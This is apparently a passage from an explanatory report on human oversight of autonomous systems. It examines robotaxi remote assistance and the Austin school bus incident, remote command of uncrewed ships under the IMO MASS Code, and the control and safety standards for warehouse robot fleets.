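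A single figure for acceptable delay in remote assistance would be hard to set, because most of the delay comes from the person. If an exchange takes five seconds, the overseas link adds about 0.2 seconds for the round trip, or 4% of the total. A stationary car and a closed road won't change in that time, but other things may move. A cyclist riding at 5 metres a second covers 25 metres during the exchange but only one metre in the extra 0.2 seconds. The information available to an assistant in the next building would therefore be almost as out of date as that available to one in Manila, and in both cases the car needs to check the road again before it moves.

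Delay would matter more if a moving car needed an answer to stay out of danger. The companies say their cars never do, because the software can stop the car safely without help. Markey's staff replied that this assumes the car can always manage a safe stop by itself. The objection is fair, but it is about the car's ability to cope without a person. A faster link would help little if the person still needed several seconds to answer.

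The better argument against Waymo's overseas staffing is that the staff may not know American road rules. A Philippine driving licence is no evidence that someone knows what American drivers must do around a school bus, and Waymo's training may or may not make up for this. Waymo already scores its assistants on correctness, so it could compare the error rates of its overseas and US assistants on the same kinds of request.

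### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented wrong answer came from Michigan. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) sets out the preliminary facts. It is by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. The road has two through lanes in each direction, no barrier separating opposing traffic, and a speed limit of 35 mph. The bus had stopped in the right westbound lane with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals. It was daylight, and the weather was clear and the road dry.

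An empty Waymo car, coming the other way in the left eastbound through lane, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the left westbound lane. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed in the right eastbound lane. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, followed by the vehicle behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, without a crash.

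Markey's staff asked whether this assistant had an American licence and whether a slow connection had given the assistant outdated information. Neither explanation looks likely. The assistant was in Michigan, where Waymo's staff need a local licence. The bus already had its signals on when the car stopped, and its stop arms were still out when the car left, so a picture that arrived a second late should have shown much the same scene. The case therefore provides no evidence of harm from overseas staff or from delay.

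The Austin incident casts doubt on the claim, made in some form by all seven companies, that a car will ignore dangerous advice. The software can reject a path if the sensors detect a cyclist in it. In Austin, though, the car had sent the assistant a question about what the bus's signals were doing, and the software may have had no better information with which to overrule the answer. A check for obstacles would not have stopped the car either, because the road ahead was clear.

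The NTSB has not explained why the assistant said no. The three vehicles in the left westbound lane, between the Waymo car and the bus, may have briefly blocked the cameras' view. Or the assistant may have seen the bus clearly and made a mistake. If the view was blocked, Waymo could send more images or let the assistant answer "can't tell". If the assistant misread a clear picture, better training or a second opinion would help more.

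Remote assistants may have played no part in many of the other cases. Waymo cars had received at least two dozen citations for passing school buses in Austin by late January, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, but the NTSB has described an assistant's answer in only one case. Waymo said that none of the events involved a collision and that its cars perform better around school buses than human drivers do.

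The NTSB labelled these findings preliminary when it released them in March 2026. CBS News had reported in January that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months. Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, has begun asking whether Waymo's 2025 recall fixed the problem, according to *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026).

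### Tesla's crashes under remote driving

Tesla's remote drivers have crashed cars they were controlling. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes two crashes in Austin that came to light in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting the descriptions in its crash reports to NHTSA. In July 2025, a car would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for help. A remote driver took control, accelerated, turned left and drove over the kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote driver hit a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph. Neither car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

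Both cars were within Tesla's 10 mph cap. The cap didn't prevent the crashes, but it limited their severity, since a car at 10 mph has about a twelfth of the kinetic energy it has at 35 mph.

Three more crashes followed in 2026. In May a remote driver in Houston hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph while getting a car out of a dead-end road. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* that in August a remote driver in Dallas touched a parked SUV at 0.4 mph while squeezing past a concrete mixer, and another in Austin hit a dumpster in an alley at about 1 mph.

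A remote takeover appears in Tesla's crash reports only if there is a crash, so Lambert's observation that every takeover in them ended in a collision doesn't show how risky takeovers are. Tesla has not disclosed how often its staff take over, so nobody outside the company can work out a crash rate. Remote drivers also face harder cases, because they take over cars that are already stuck, often in tight spaces. A fair comparison would be with people who recover similarly stuck cars from the driver's seat.

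The reports also do not establish that delay was to blame. At 0.4 mph, a car moves only nine centimetres in half a second. That distance might matter beside a concrete mixer, but a poor view of the gap could explain the contact just as well. Tesla gave Markey no latency figures. In its letter of 26 March, it also left out his question about crashes in which remote staff had played a part, although the fence and barricade crashes had both happened by then.

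The Houston filing shows how loosely companies can use these terms. Tesla entered the driver type as "Remote (Commercial / Test)", but its description called the same person a "remote assistance operator". The operator was steering the car remotely when it hit a tree stump, and SAE's definitions classify remote steering as driving, whatever the job title.

### Advice or a share in the driving?

Waymo says its remote assistants offer "advice, not control", and the way they work supports this. They have no steering wheel or brake, they don't follow a car through its trip, and the software can reject their suggestions. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and found that it followed the industry's best practice for remote assistance. The audit also examined whether the work counted as assistance rather than remote driving. The audit is useful evidence about Waymo's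 procedures, but an industry consortium wrote the best practice, and a programme can follow it without catching every wrong answer.

An incident in Santa Monica, California, fits Waymo's description fairly well. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a student who had entered the road between two queuing vehicles. She reported minor injuries. The software did the braking, which no assistant could have done in time. But after calling the emergency services, a remote assistant in Novi directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

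Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that remote assistants are drivers "in a very real sense", even though they don't operate the controls. He says that an assistant who tells a car the colour of a traffic light has done part of the driving task by recognising the light. Waymo calls such an answer just one more input to the software, but Koopman points out that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to the computer that sets a modern car's wheel torque. On this view, anyone who supplies something the car needs to drive safely, and who can cause an unsafe act by getting it wrong, shares in the driving.

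People can influence a driver without driving. A passenger who says "it's clear on my side" may cause a crash, but we would still say that the person at the wheel was driving. Remote assistants are comparable to this passenger only if the driver can look for himself. If a parked van blocks his view and he pulls out because the passenger said it was clear, the passenger has done part of the looking for him. The Austin car seems closer to this case, because its software had prompted the assistant to identify the thing that should have kept it waiting.

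Koopman also suggests that a Waymo car may drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it asks for help. This is less convincing, because a Level 2 driver must supervise constantly and be ready to brake, and a Waymo assistant does neither. Calling the car Level 2 would wrongly suggest that a person was supervising it. It seems more accurate to say that the car remains at Level 4 but relies on a person for one judgement, and that SAE's levels don't describe this arrangement well.

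The dispute is therefore partly about what to call the assistant and partly about how much the car depends on the assistant's answers, which people could measure. The most useful test would be to give the software deliberately wrong answers, in simulation or on a closed course, and count how many it acts on. If it rejected nearly all of them, "advice" would be a fair description. If it acted on most of them, Koopman would be right about the car's dependence on the assistant, which is the part of the dispute that matters for safety.

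The results would need to be separated by type of question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that assistants gave 900 wrong answers about paths and 100 about what something meant, such as a signal or a sign. If the software rejected 99% of the wrong answers about paths but only 20% of those about meaning, it would act on 9 of the first and 80 of the second. Its overall rejection rate would be 91%, even though it followed most of the wrong answers about meaning, the kind given in Austin.

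The disputed cases are those in which a remote assistant's answer changed what the car did, so Waymo's claim that its software resolves most questions before anyone answers doesn't settle them. Waymo logs every interaction between an assistant and a car, so investigators should be able to find out whether the car in Austin would have kept waiting if the assistant had said nothing. If so, the assistant's "No" set the car moving. If the software was about to drive on anyway, the assistant failed to correct a mistake the car was already making.

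## Command of a ship from the shore

A remote assistant who answers a query from a Waymo car is not in charge of the trip, but a ship must always have a master in legal command. Command involves more than steering. The master approves the route, directs the crew, can put safety ahead of the company's instructions, and remains responsible for the ship even while asleep, when another officer keeps watch.

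Command went to one person on the bridge for practical reasons. Owners once could not contact a ship at sea, so someone aboard had to be able to decide without them. A fire or an approaching ship leaves little time for argument, so one person's orders have to prevail. The bridge had the best view, the instruments and the means of steering. Safety treaties came to presuppose this arrangement. IMO's *Autonomous shipping*, which summarises a review of those treaties, mentions provisions on manual operations and alarms on the bridge, on firefighting by personnel, and on information that must be on board.

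An owner can reach the ship by satellite at any time, but one person's orders must still prevail. Whether that person can work ashore depends mostly on how well a remote operations centre can reproduce the bridge's view and controls. The law is fairly flexible about where that person works. According to da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) calls for a qualified master in charge of each ship but does not make the bridge the legal source of command.

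### Modes of operation and the master's place

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026. The Code describes a "mode of operation" by whether a function is autonomous or remotely operated, and whether people are on board. It has no numbered levels like those for cars. One ship can combine several modes, for example if a person ashore takes over the steering near the coast. For each function and each phase of the voyage, the ship's official record should show whether a person or software does the work, who supervises it, and whether they are aboard or ashore.

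The Code's rules on the master apply in every mode:

- The master is responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times.
- Only one master is responsible for a ship at any given time, though command may pass between several masters during a voyage.
- The master may be on board or in a remote operations centre.
- If there are crew or other persons on board, the master should be on board too.
- A master who takes over command should first have enough time and information to understand the situation.

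The Code is voluntary, so nearly all its provisions use the word "should". They become binding only if a flag state makes them a condition of approval.

Under the fourth rule, a master can command from the shore only if nobody is on board. Read literally, the rule would require the master to board whenever a pilot comes to guide the ship into port, a technician comes to repair a pump, or the ship picks up a survivor from the sea. Yet under the Code's chapter on rescue, survivors should be able to communicate with a remote operations centre, which suggests that the drafters did not expect a master to be aboard. A flag state could sensibly limit the rule to people who sail with the ship as planned, but the text doesn't do so.

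### What the people in charge must be able to do

Anyone responsible for managing the ship, aboard or ashore, should be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise it, verify its decisions "as appropriate", and override it if required. They should have "ample time" to understand a situation before they take control. The navigation override should be simple, take effect immediately, and be independent of the system it overrides, so that a fault in the navigation software doesn't also disable the override. The software may draw up a voyage plan, but it should not use or change one without the master's approval.

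These provisions would have helped Ben, the warehouse supervisor whose stop button was useless because his screen showed only completed orders. They don't settle how much a master must understand. The Code calls for software to be "explainable" in all its decision-making. In Da Luz's reading, masters need not be able to reconstruct every step of a computation if they can judge whether its result is reliable in the conditions the designers planned for. This seems the only workable reading, since few masters could trace how software identified a fishing boat from radar and camera data.

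Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, finds a contradiction in a late draft of the Code, which defined autonomous equipment as working without human intervention but also required human oversight and control. She therefore doubts that any function could be completely autonomous in practice. Her objection is weaker than it looks, because a ship can choose its own course without help while a person keeps the power to overrule it, just as a lift works by itself but has a stop button.

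Under another provision in the final text, which is harder to defend, the people responsible for managing the ship should "always be able and prepared to take over" from its autonomous functions. This makes the ship more like a Level 3 car than a Level 4 one, because its safety depends on a person taking over. A master who is ashore can do so only while the data link works.

### The centre, its staff and its ships

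A remote operations centre should have a separate certificate for each ship it operates. Its staff need training in remote operation and at least the qualifications that the international convention on seafarers' training sets for the same work aboard. This is stricter than Waymo's requirement of an ordinary driving licence, but the jobs differ, because a ship's remote operator may have to navigate. Only one place may control the ship at a time, and displays aboard and ashore should show which. Otherwise, two people might give conflicting orders, or each might assume the other was in control.

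A flag state may treat the shore centre as an extension of the bridge when applying the watchkeeping rules. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records one delegation's objection that there was not yet enough experience of how such centres perform, but the committee kept the provision. The Code also lets a separate company run the centre under its own safety management system, so the master's orders may have to pass between two companies.

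The text allows each ship only one master at a time, but it has no express rule on whether one master may command several ships. Other provisions are clearly written for centres that look after several ships. Such a centre needs a separate crewing document for each ship and an overall plan for keeping watch, which every flag state involved must approve. If a centre has approval for one ship, adding another may require a fresh review. Screens that show alerts from several ships should sort them by ship and let staff pass one ship's alerts to a colleague.

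The flag state therefore has to decide. A shared master would have difficulty if two ships had emergencies at once. The Code says that the master, among others, should be able to take control of a ship until its emergency is over, and one person can hardly do this properly for two ships. The master could hand one of them over, but the new master would need time to understand the situation when there was little to spare. The committee might have dealt with this through rules on delegating the master's tasks, but in May it agreed that it didn't need separate provisions on delegation "at this stage".

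Ships in trial and service provide little evidence on this question so far. One technician ashore oversees the three vessels in the Norwegian trial, but the vessels still have crews. Under the Code's rule, their masters belong aboard, so the trial tests remote supervision rather than remote command. IMO reports that Japan's trials used four vessels and two remote operations centres, but it gives no staff numbers, so its account doesn't show how many ships each person watched.

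Kasimatis reports that the electric container ship Yara Birkeland has worked under human supervision since 2022, but also does not say how many people are involved. Another container ship, Zhi Fei, was the first to complete a fully autonomous end-to-end voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026). However, Kei's *MASS Momentum* (2026) describes a shift in the industry from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones. Kei is a vice president of ABS, a classification society that, like DNV, checks such ships for a fee.

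### The link and what happens when it fails

The Code requires the data link to be good enough for the particular ship and voyage, taking into account bandwidth, delay, reliability and weather, but it sets no maximum delay or minimum speed. The link should keep its full capacity after any single failure, and if capacity falls, the most important data should take priority. At the May session, some delegates said the Code paid too little attention to connectivity. They wanted an analysis of network capacity and an oversight arrangement like the one for the radio system that ships use to send distress calls.

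A ship's correct response to a failed link depends on its "operational envelope", the Code's term for the capabilities and limits within which the ship as a whole can operate safely. The examples in the table are invented.

| Condition | Meaning in the Code | Example with the data link |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded state | One system is outside its limits, but the ship is still within its envelope | One of two satellite links fails, and the other carries all the data |
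| Fallback state | The ship cannot stay within its envelope and enters a state that its designers planned | Both links fail, and the ship goes to a quiet area to wait |
| Contingency plan | The ship's problem goes beyond what the fallback state covers | The waiting ship also loses its engine, and the company sends a tug |
| Unsafe state | The ship is outside its envelope but not in a fallback state | Both links fail, and the ship carries on as if they were working |

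The fallback state is the ship's version of a safe state. Designers must plan how the ship enters and recovers from it, in a way that people can test. In that state, the ship should avoid harming people, other ships or the environment. Depending on the risk, the ship may need more than one independent fallback available at any time. It should also be possible to drop the anchor with no one aboard.

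Losing the link does not automatically put a ship into a fallback state. A five-minute outage may count only as a degraded state if the approved envelope allows ten minutes without contact, but the ship must enter a fallback state if the envelope requires constant contact. The company seeking approval proposes these limits and the flag state reviews them, long before the voyage. The Code is stricter about communication lost through a security incident, after which the ship should enter a fallback state until it has a secure connection again.

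### A lost link in a busy strait

Suppose an uncrewed container ship is passing through a busy strait at 12 knots, with its master in a remote operations centre. The link between the ship and the centre fails when a ferry crossing from the right is 1.5 nautical miles away. The distance between the two vessels is shrinking at 18 knots, so they will meet in five minutes. The collision regulations require the container ship to keep clear because the ferry is on its right.

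The ship needs two minutes to turn clear, and the master would need about a minute to understand the situation once the link returned. She can make the decision only if the link returns within two minutes, and if it takes four, the software has to decide.

Every option carries some risk. If the ship turns right to pass behind the ferry, it will head towards a fishing boat. If it slows down to let the ferry pass ahead, a tanker behind it may come too close. If it stops, it will lose most of its ability to steer, and a two-knot current will carry it about 60 metres a minute. A fallback that always stopped the ship would therefore be dangerous here. The ship has to keep avoiding other vessels until it reaches somewhere it can safely wait, so the software must be good enough to navigate the strait alone.

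The ferry's captain may not know that the master has lost contact. The Code gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones. The collision regulations make allowances for a vessel "not under command", meaning one that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require. A ship that can still steer itself would probably not qualify, even though nobody is commanding it in the everyday sense.

During the outage, the master can neither command an action nor stop the ship, so she has lost two of the four powers that make up control. She never had the third, the power to change the software. She used the fourth, the power to set the task and its limits, when she approved the voyage plan, and she could have used it to keep the ship out of the strait. This gave her some control over the outcome if she knew how reliable the link was there and what the ship would do without it. If the company gave her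 a ship with a fallback she didn't understand, she was responsible for the outcome but had no control over it.

A master on an ordinary ship is also responsible for things she doesn't control from moment to moment. If she is asleep when the ferry appears, the officer on watch makes the turn. But that officer is qualified, understands the danger, and can wake her or answer for the decision. When an uncrewed ship loses its link to shore, nobody on board can alert the master or answer for the decision.

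Da Luz calls this a "capability gap", in which someone has responsibility without the information, time, authority or means of intervention needed to carry it out. His term fits the case better than "responsibility gap", because the Code is clear about who is responsible. It is less clear whether the ship complies with the Code. The master should "have the means to intervene when necessary", and in the strait she does not. But the Code also provides for lost links, so it probably does not require an unbroken connection. On that reading, the Code does not guarantee that a person can intervene in the situation where one might be most needed.

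Restoring the link could create a new danger. If it comes back after four minutes, the ship is already turning, and the master's last clear picture is four minutes old. She can override the software immediately, but doing so before she understands the turn might cause the collision that the software was avoiding. It would be safer for the software to keep control until she deliberately takes it back.

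Companies could reduce the problem by changing the mode of operation for the strait, with a master and crew boarding beforehand and leaving afterwards. The Code allows this, since several masters may take turns during a voyage, but it would cost money and remove part of the reason for an uncrewed ship. Companies could also use a shore station with its own short-range radio link, provided that it didn't share equipment or a power supply with the satellite link. Flag states could require companies to cut the link during trials, with other vessels nearby. The Code already calls for tests of fallback states and says that simulation should not replace full-scale testing.

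### The flag state's duties

A flag state's oversight of a ship is harder when the master is ashore. Article 94 of UNCLOS requires a state to exercise effective jurisdiction and control over ships that fly its flag, which includes ensuring that each ship has a properly qualified master and officers. A ship registered in one country might have its master in a second country while it sails through the waters of a third. The flag state would then need to inspect a centre on foreign soil, and it could struggle to enforce its rules against a master who never enters its territory. Certification helps, because the flag state can withdraw the centre's certificate for that ship.

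Da Luz argues that the Code gives flag states a way to show that they still meet this duty when the master is ashore. They could cite the ship's approval, crewing, data link and override. But he warns against treating a voluntary code as one of the "generally accepted" international rules that Article 94 requires states to follow. Some states may struggle to use the Code at all. Delegates at the May session noted that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee these ships.

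Article 98 also obliges flag states to require their masters to help people in danger at sea, as far as can reasonably be expected. An uncrewed ship can relay a distress call or stay near a lifeboat, but it may have no way to lift an exhausted swimmer aboard. A shipowner could argue that nobody can reasonably expect more of a ship without a crew. Accepting this too readily would let owners escape much of the duty by removing the crew, so it is better to apply the reasonableness test at the design stage, when the owner can still add equipment. The Code asks for a rescue plan for each ship, equipment that works without a crew, and somewhere safe for survivors to stay.

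Friedman also asks whether a spill that a machine caused without human intervention would count as pollution under UNCLOS, which defines pollution as something people introduce into the sea. It probably would, because the definition includes what people introduce indirectly, and people built the ship, loaded its fuel and sent it out. Her concern about coastal states is stronger. A ship that continuously records its surroundings might gather information that affects a coastal state's security, and its passage might then no longer count as "innocent", the condition on which foreign ships may cross territorial waters.

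### Open liability and the path to binding rules

The Code makes the master responsible for operating the ship safely, but this doesn't determine who pays for a collision or whether anyone has committed a crime. During the May session, one state wanted the preamble to stress liability, including possible strict liability for ships with more autonomy, but the adopted preamble doesn't mention liability. Under the Code, software should be traceable to the organisations that develop, deploy or operate it, and ships should keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. In the strait, the ship's own records would be essential, since the centre would have received nothing during the outage. Such records could help a court apply liability law.

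IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version of the Code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Several delegations thought these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The Maritime Executive reported that the Code could become mandatory as early as 2028, but IMO gives that as the year for developing the mandatory version.

Before then, IMO plans an "experience-building phase", in which states and companies report how the voluntary Code is working. The working group ran out of time in May to discuss how to organise the phase, so the committee left this to its December 2026 session. IMO had announced no outcome by 4 December. Japan had proposed a standard feedback form. Da Luz wants the phase to cover degraded links, transfers of command, competing alerts from several ships and attempts to override the software under time pressure. He argues that failed interventions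 and near misses may be more informative than routine voyages, because they show when a master can no longer use their authority.

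## Central direction of warehouse robots

A program called the fleet manager sends most of the commands to warehouse robots, often to hundreds at once. A ship must always have a master, but nobody holds an equivalent position on a warehouse floor. Employees can stop robots or close off an area, but they rarely steer them.

### From an order to a route

A fleet manager uses a simplified map of the floor. *DeepFleet* (2025), from Amazon Robotics, represents the floor as a graph, a set of points joined by the moves a robot may make between them. Each robot has a position, a heading, a goal and possibly a load. It can drive forward, turn, load, unload or wait.

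Products differ in detail, but a typical job goes like this:

1. An order arrives, and the software finds a shelving unit that holds the item.
2. The fleet manager assigns the job to a robot, which may not be the nearest one if that robot is stuck in a queue.
3. It plans a route and reserves the points along it, so that no other robot can use them at the same time.
4. The robot sets off and releases each point as it leaves.
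5. If a robot gets stuck, the fleet manager closes the points around it and replans the routes that cross them.

A central planner can reserve routes for one robot at a time, with each new route avoiding those already reserved. Suppose robot A has reserved a crossing for two seconds, and robot B would arrive just as A does. B could wait two seconds or take a detour that adds five. Waiting is quicker for B, but if three more robots are close behind, it delays all four, for a total of eight robot-seconds, while the detour adds only five.

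Another method, conflict-based search, plans each robot's best route separately and then looks for clashes. At each clash, it tries keeping one robot out of the contested spot, then the other, and searches for the best combination of routes. According to *DeepFleet*, methods like these often do well with idealised robots but struggle to scale once the calculation includes how real robots accelerate and turn. Real robots also run late, which can cause clashes in a plan that had none. In a deadlock, four robots around a square may each be waiting for the point that the next one occupies, and none can move until the fleet manager sends one of them elsewhere.

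Amazon built the DeepFleet models to predict this kind of trouble, using movement data from hundreds of thousands of its robots. It compared four designs on seven days of data from seven warehouse floors not used in training. Each model predicted the robots' movements for the next 60 seconds. The best model overall used only data on each robot's surroundings, including its 30 nearest neighbours, and was trained on about 5 million robot-hours.

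Amazon reports that that model's predicted paths were off by 8.7 metres on average, even after an adjustment for differences in timing. The model predicted congestion delay much more accurately, with a relative error of 3.4%. Congestion delay is the share of travel time that robots lose because other robots are in the way. If a trip takes 50 seconds but would take 40 on an empty floor, the share is 20%, and a 3.4% error would put the model's prediction at about 19.3% or 20.7%.

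Predictions that are off by several metres are far too inaccurate to keep two robots apart, so a model like this could advise a route planner but not replace reservations. The tests measured how accurate the predictions were, not whether orders left the warehouse sooner. Amazon suggests uses such as rerouting robots before a jam forms, but says it hopes to eventually apply the model outside simulation.

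### Four layers of control

Reservations keep robots away from each other but don't protect a person the fleet manager isn't tracking, so warehouses need other layers of control.

| Layer | What it does | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet manager | Keeps routes apart and closes areas to robots | A wrong position, a lost wireless link, an unexpected person |
| Robot's own obstacle detection | Slows the robot or holds it back from an obstacle | Something hidden behind a shelf, or something the sensors miss |
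| Safety-rated stop | Halts the robot when a protective scanner, gate or emergency button triggers it | A person closer than the stopping distance, or a fault in the device |
| Authorised staff | Enter the area to clear fallen items or recover robots | Haste, or a robot they haven't noticed |

The safety-rated stop should work even if the fleet manager and the robot's navigation software have both failed. "Safety-rated" means that designers have shown it to be reliable enough for its purpose, usually on a scale of performance levels from a to e, where e is the most demanding. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives the default levels for robotic arms. A protective stop, which a device such as a scanner triggers, needs level d, while an emergency stop needs only level c. The emergency stop's level is lower because it should be a backup for the other safeguards, as it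 depends on somebody noticing the danger and reaching the button.

### A worker steps into an aisle

Suppose a robot is travelling at 1.5 metres a second when a worker steps out from behind a shelving unit two metres ahead. The robot travels 0.3 metres in the 0.2 seconds its protective scanner and brakes take to respond. It then travels another 1.1 metres while slowing at 1 metre per second squared. It stops after about 1.4 metres, 0.6 metres from the worker.

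The fleet manager could not have stopped the robot in time. If a round trip to a server had delayed the stop command by one second, the robot would have hit the worker at about 1.4 metres a second. Once the robot reports that it has stopped, the fleet manager can close the aisle and send the other robots around it.

ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, covers robots that carry loads. ANSI, the American standards institute, explains that the brakes should apply themselves if the power fails or the truck loses control of its speed or steering. They should also be able to stop the truck within the range at which it detects people. The robot above would meet this requirement if its scanner could detect people 1.5 metres ahead. But if the worker had stepped out only one metre away, the robot would still have been moving at 0.9 metres a second when it reached them. A shorter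 reaction time would help a little, but slowing the robot near blind corners would help more, since at 0.6 metres a second it needs only 0.3 metres to stop.

The floor also affects stopping distance, as the international standards body ISO recognises in the scope of ISO 3691-4. If spilled liquid halved the robot's braking, the robot would need about 2.6 metres to stop and would hit the worker who had stepped out two metres ahead.

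A fenced area avoids most of this by keeping people out while the robots are moving. A specialist who needs to enter first asks the fleet manager to clear the area. If someone opens a gate without asking, a switch on the gate should stop the robots behind it. If a person could reach a robot before it stops, the gate should also stay locked until the danger is over. Restarting needs its own safeguards, because closing the gate or releasing an emergency button should not be enough to set a robot moving.

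### Three robots collide at Erith

Fences and scanners protect people from robots, but robots can also damage each other. On 16 July 2021, three robots collided and started a fire at the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London. Ocado's robots run on top of a large grid and lift groceries out of the storage below.

According to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021), about 800 employees had left the building before firefighters arrived, and nobody reported an injury. The brigade received the call at 12:42 and had the fire under control at 02:17 the next morning. It sent 15 engines and around 100 firefighters, who found the fire "very deep seated". Bateman (2021) reported in *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders* that customers lost their orders.

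Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado’s Erith CFC* (2021) mentioned reports that two robots had collided but said the fire brigade considered the cause of the fire unclear. Ten days after the fire, Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributed it to a collision between three robots. Ocado said that the sprinklers had come on and that the fire had damaged less than 1% of the grid. It credited the limited damage to fire protection measures, many of which it had added after a safety review in 2019. Deliveries from a separate part of the site resumed on 18 July.

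Ocado did not explain why the robots collided. A robot might have been in the wrong place, a part might have failed, or the fleet manager might have allowed two routes to cross, and each cause would need a different repair. Ocado also did not say how quickly the robots or their software detected the collision, but it gave more detail about the response. The evacuation and the sprinklers limited the harm after the measures for keeping robots apart had failed, and neither required anyone to know what had gone wrong on the grid. Stopping the robots could have prevented further collisions but would not have put out the fire.

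### What Ben's screen would have to show

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires autonomous mobile machines to work inside a protected enclosure, detect nearby people and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk. Where relevant, they must also have a "supervisory function", which lets a supervisor remotely receive information and give a few orders.

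The supervisor may stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The permitted actions do not include steering it through its work. The information the supervisor receives must show completely and accurately what the machine is doing in its working area, and must alert the supervisor to dangers that need intervention. The machine must carry out its own safety functions even while following a remote order, and it must not operate if the supervisory function is inactive.

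The screen Ben used to supervise a fleet showed only completed orders, so it could not legally have been his supervisory function. But the law would not require him to watch a camera feed all day. It defines supervision as "non permanent", and its ergonomic principles include avoiding monitoring that demands long concentration.

One badly drafted clause allows remote orders, including an order to stop, only when the supervisor can see the machine's working area and the protective devices are operational. Read literally, this would disable Ben's stop button when his camera failed, which is when he might most want it. The sensible design is for the machine to stop by itself when the camera fails, and the rule against operating without an active supervisory function supports this.

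### Standards and dates

ISO 3691-4 covers trucks whether their control system is on board or separate, so a fleet management system can fall within the standard. It does not cover trucks that rely only on rails or guides, which probably excludes robots like Ocado's. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023) was still the current edition in June 2026.

ISO 10218, revised in February 2025, covers robotic arms. Part 1 covers the robot's design and Part 2 its installation in a workplace. The revision sets limits on the force and pressure of contact between robots and people who work beside them without a fence. It also distinguishes between pushing a person aside and trapping them, because a trapped person cannot move away. Part 2 does not cover the movement of arms mounted on driverless trucks (ISO, 2025). A machine that drives up to a shelf and picks an item therefore needs more than one standard,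 and somebody has to check that it remains safe when it drives and picks at the same time.

Standards are voluntary, but they can make it easier to comply with the law. On 7 September 2026 the European Commission listed the new ISO 10218 under the Machinery Directive, so manufacturers who follow the standard are presumed to meet the directive's corresponding requirements. The Machinery Regulation replaces that directive four and a half months later, so manufacturers will need to check which standards carry the same presumption under the new law.

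Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The change did not delay the Machinery Regulation's start date of January 2027.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why. The article argues that the European Union's Machinery Regulation has no equivalent to the AI Act's specific duties, such as those on data governance. The regulation indeed doesn't govern training data in that way, but it does require an outside assessment of safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning. For machines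 designed to work with varying autonomy, it also requires records of the safety software's decisions. The forklift's missing record might therefore break the law even before the Commission acts.

A route predictor such as DeepFleet would probably not count as a safety function if the robots' protective stops worked without it. Amazon could then change the predictor often without having to prove each time that the robots would still stop for people.

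### When four firms run one floor

Amazon makes and runs its own robots, so under the Machinery Regulation it would be the manufacturer of those it puts into service in Europe, even though it doesn't sell them. In many other warehouses, a retailer operates the site, one firm makes the robots, an integrator installs them along with the gates and the fleet manager, and a cloud company hosts the software.

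During a shift, the retailer decides what work the robots do, who may enter their area and when they stop. But it depends on choices the integrator made earlier, such as where the robots may drive and which ones stop when a gate opens. The robot maker usually controls the software that runs the brakes. The host gives the robots no orders, but a failure in its data centre could stop them all.

The law mostly follows these divisions. Machines that work together as "an integral whole" count as one machine, so the integrator will probably be the manufacturer of the complete installation and must assess the risks that arise between its parts. The Regulation gives the cloud host no role of its own, but it requires the manufacturer to ensure that losing the network connection does not create a danger. The retailer could be in charge of a floor it doesn't understand without the information that ISO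 10218 entitles it to receive from the integrator, including a manual that explains the installation's intended use and limits. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* advises customers to read this information.

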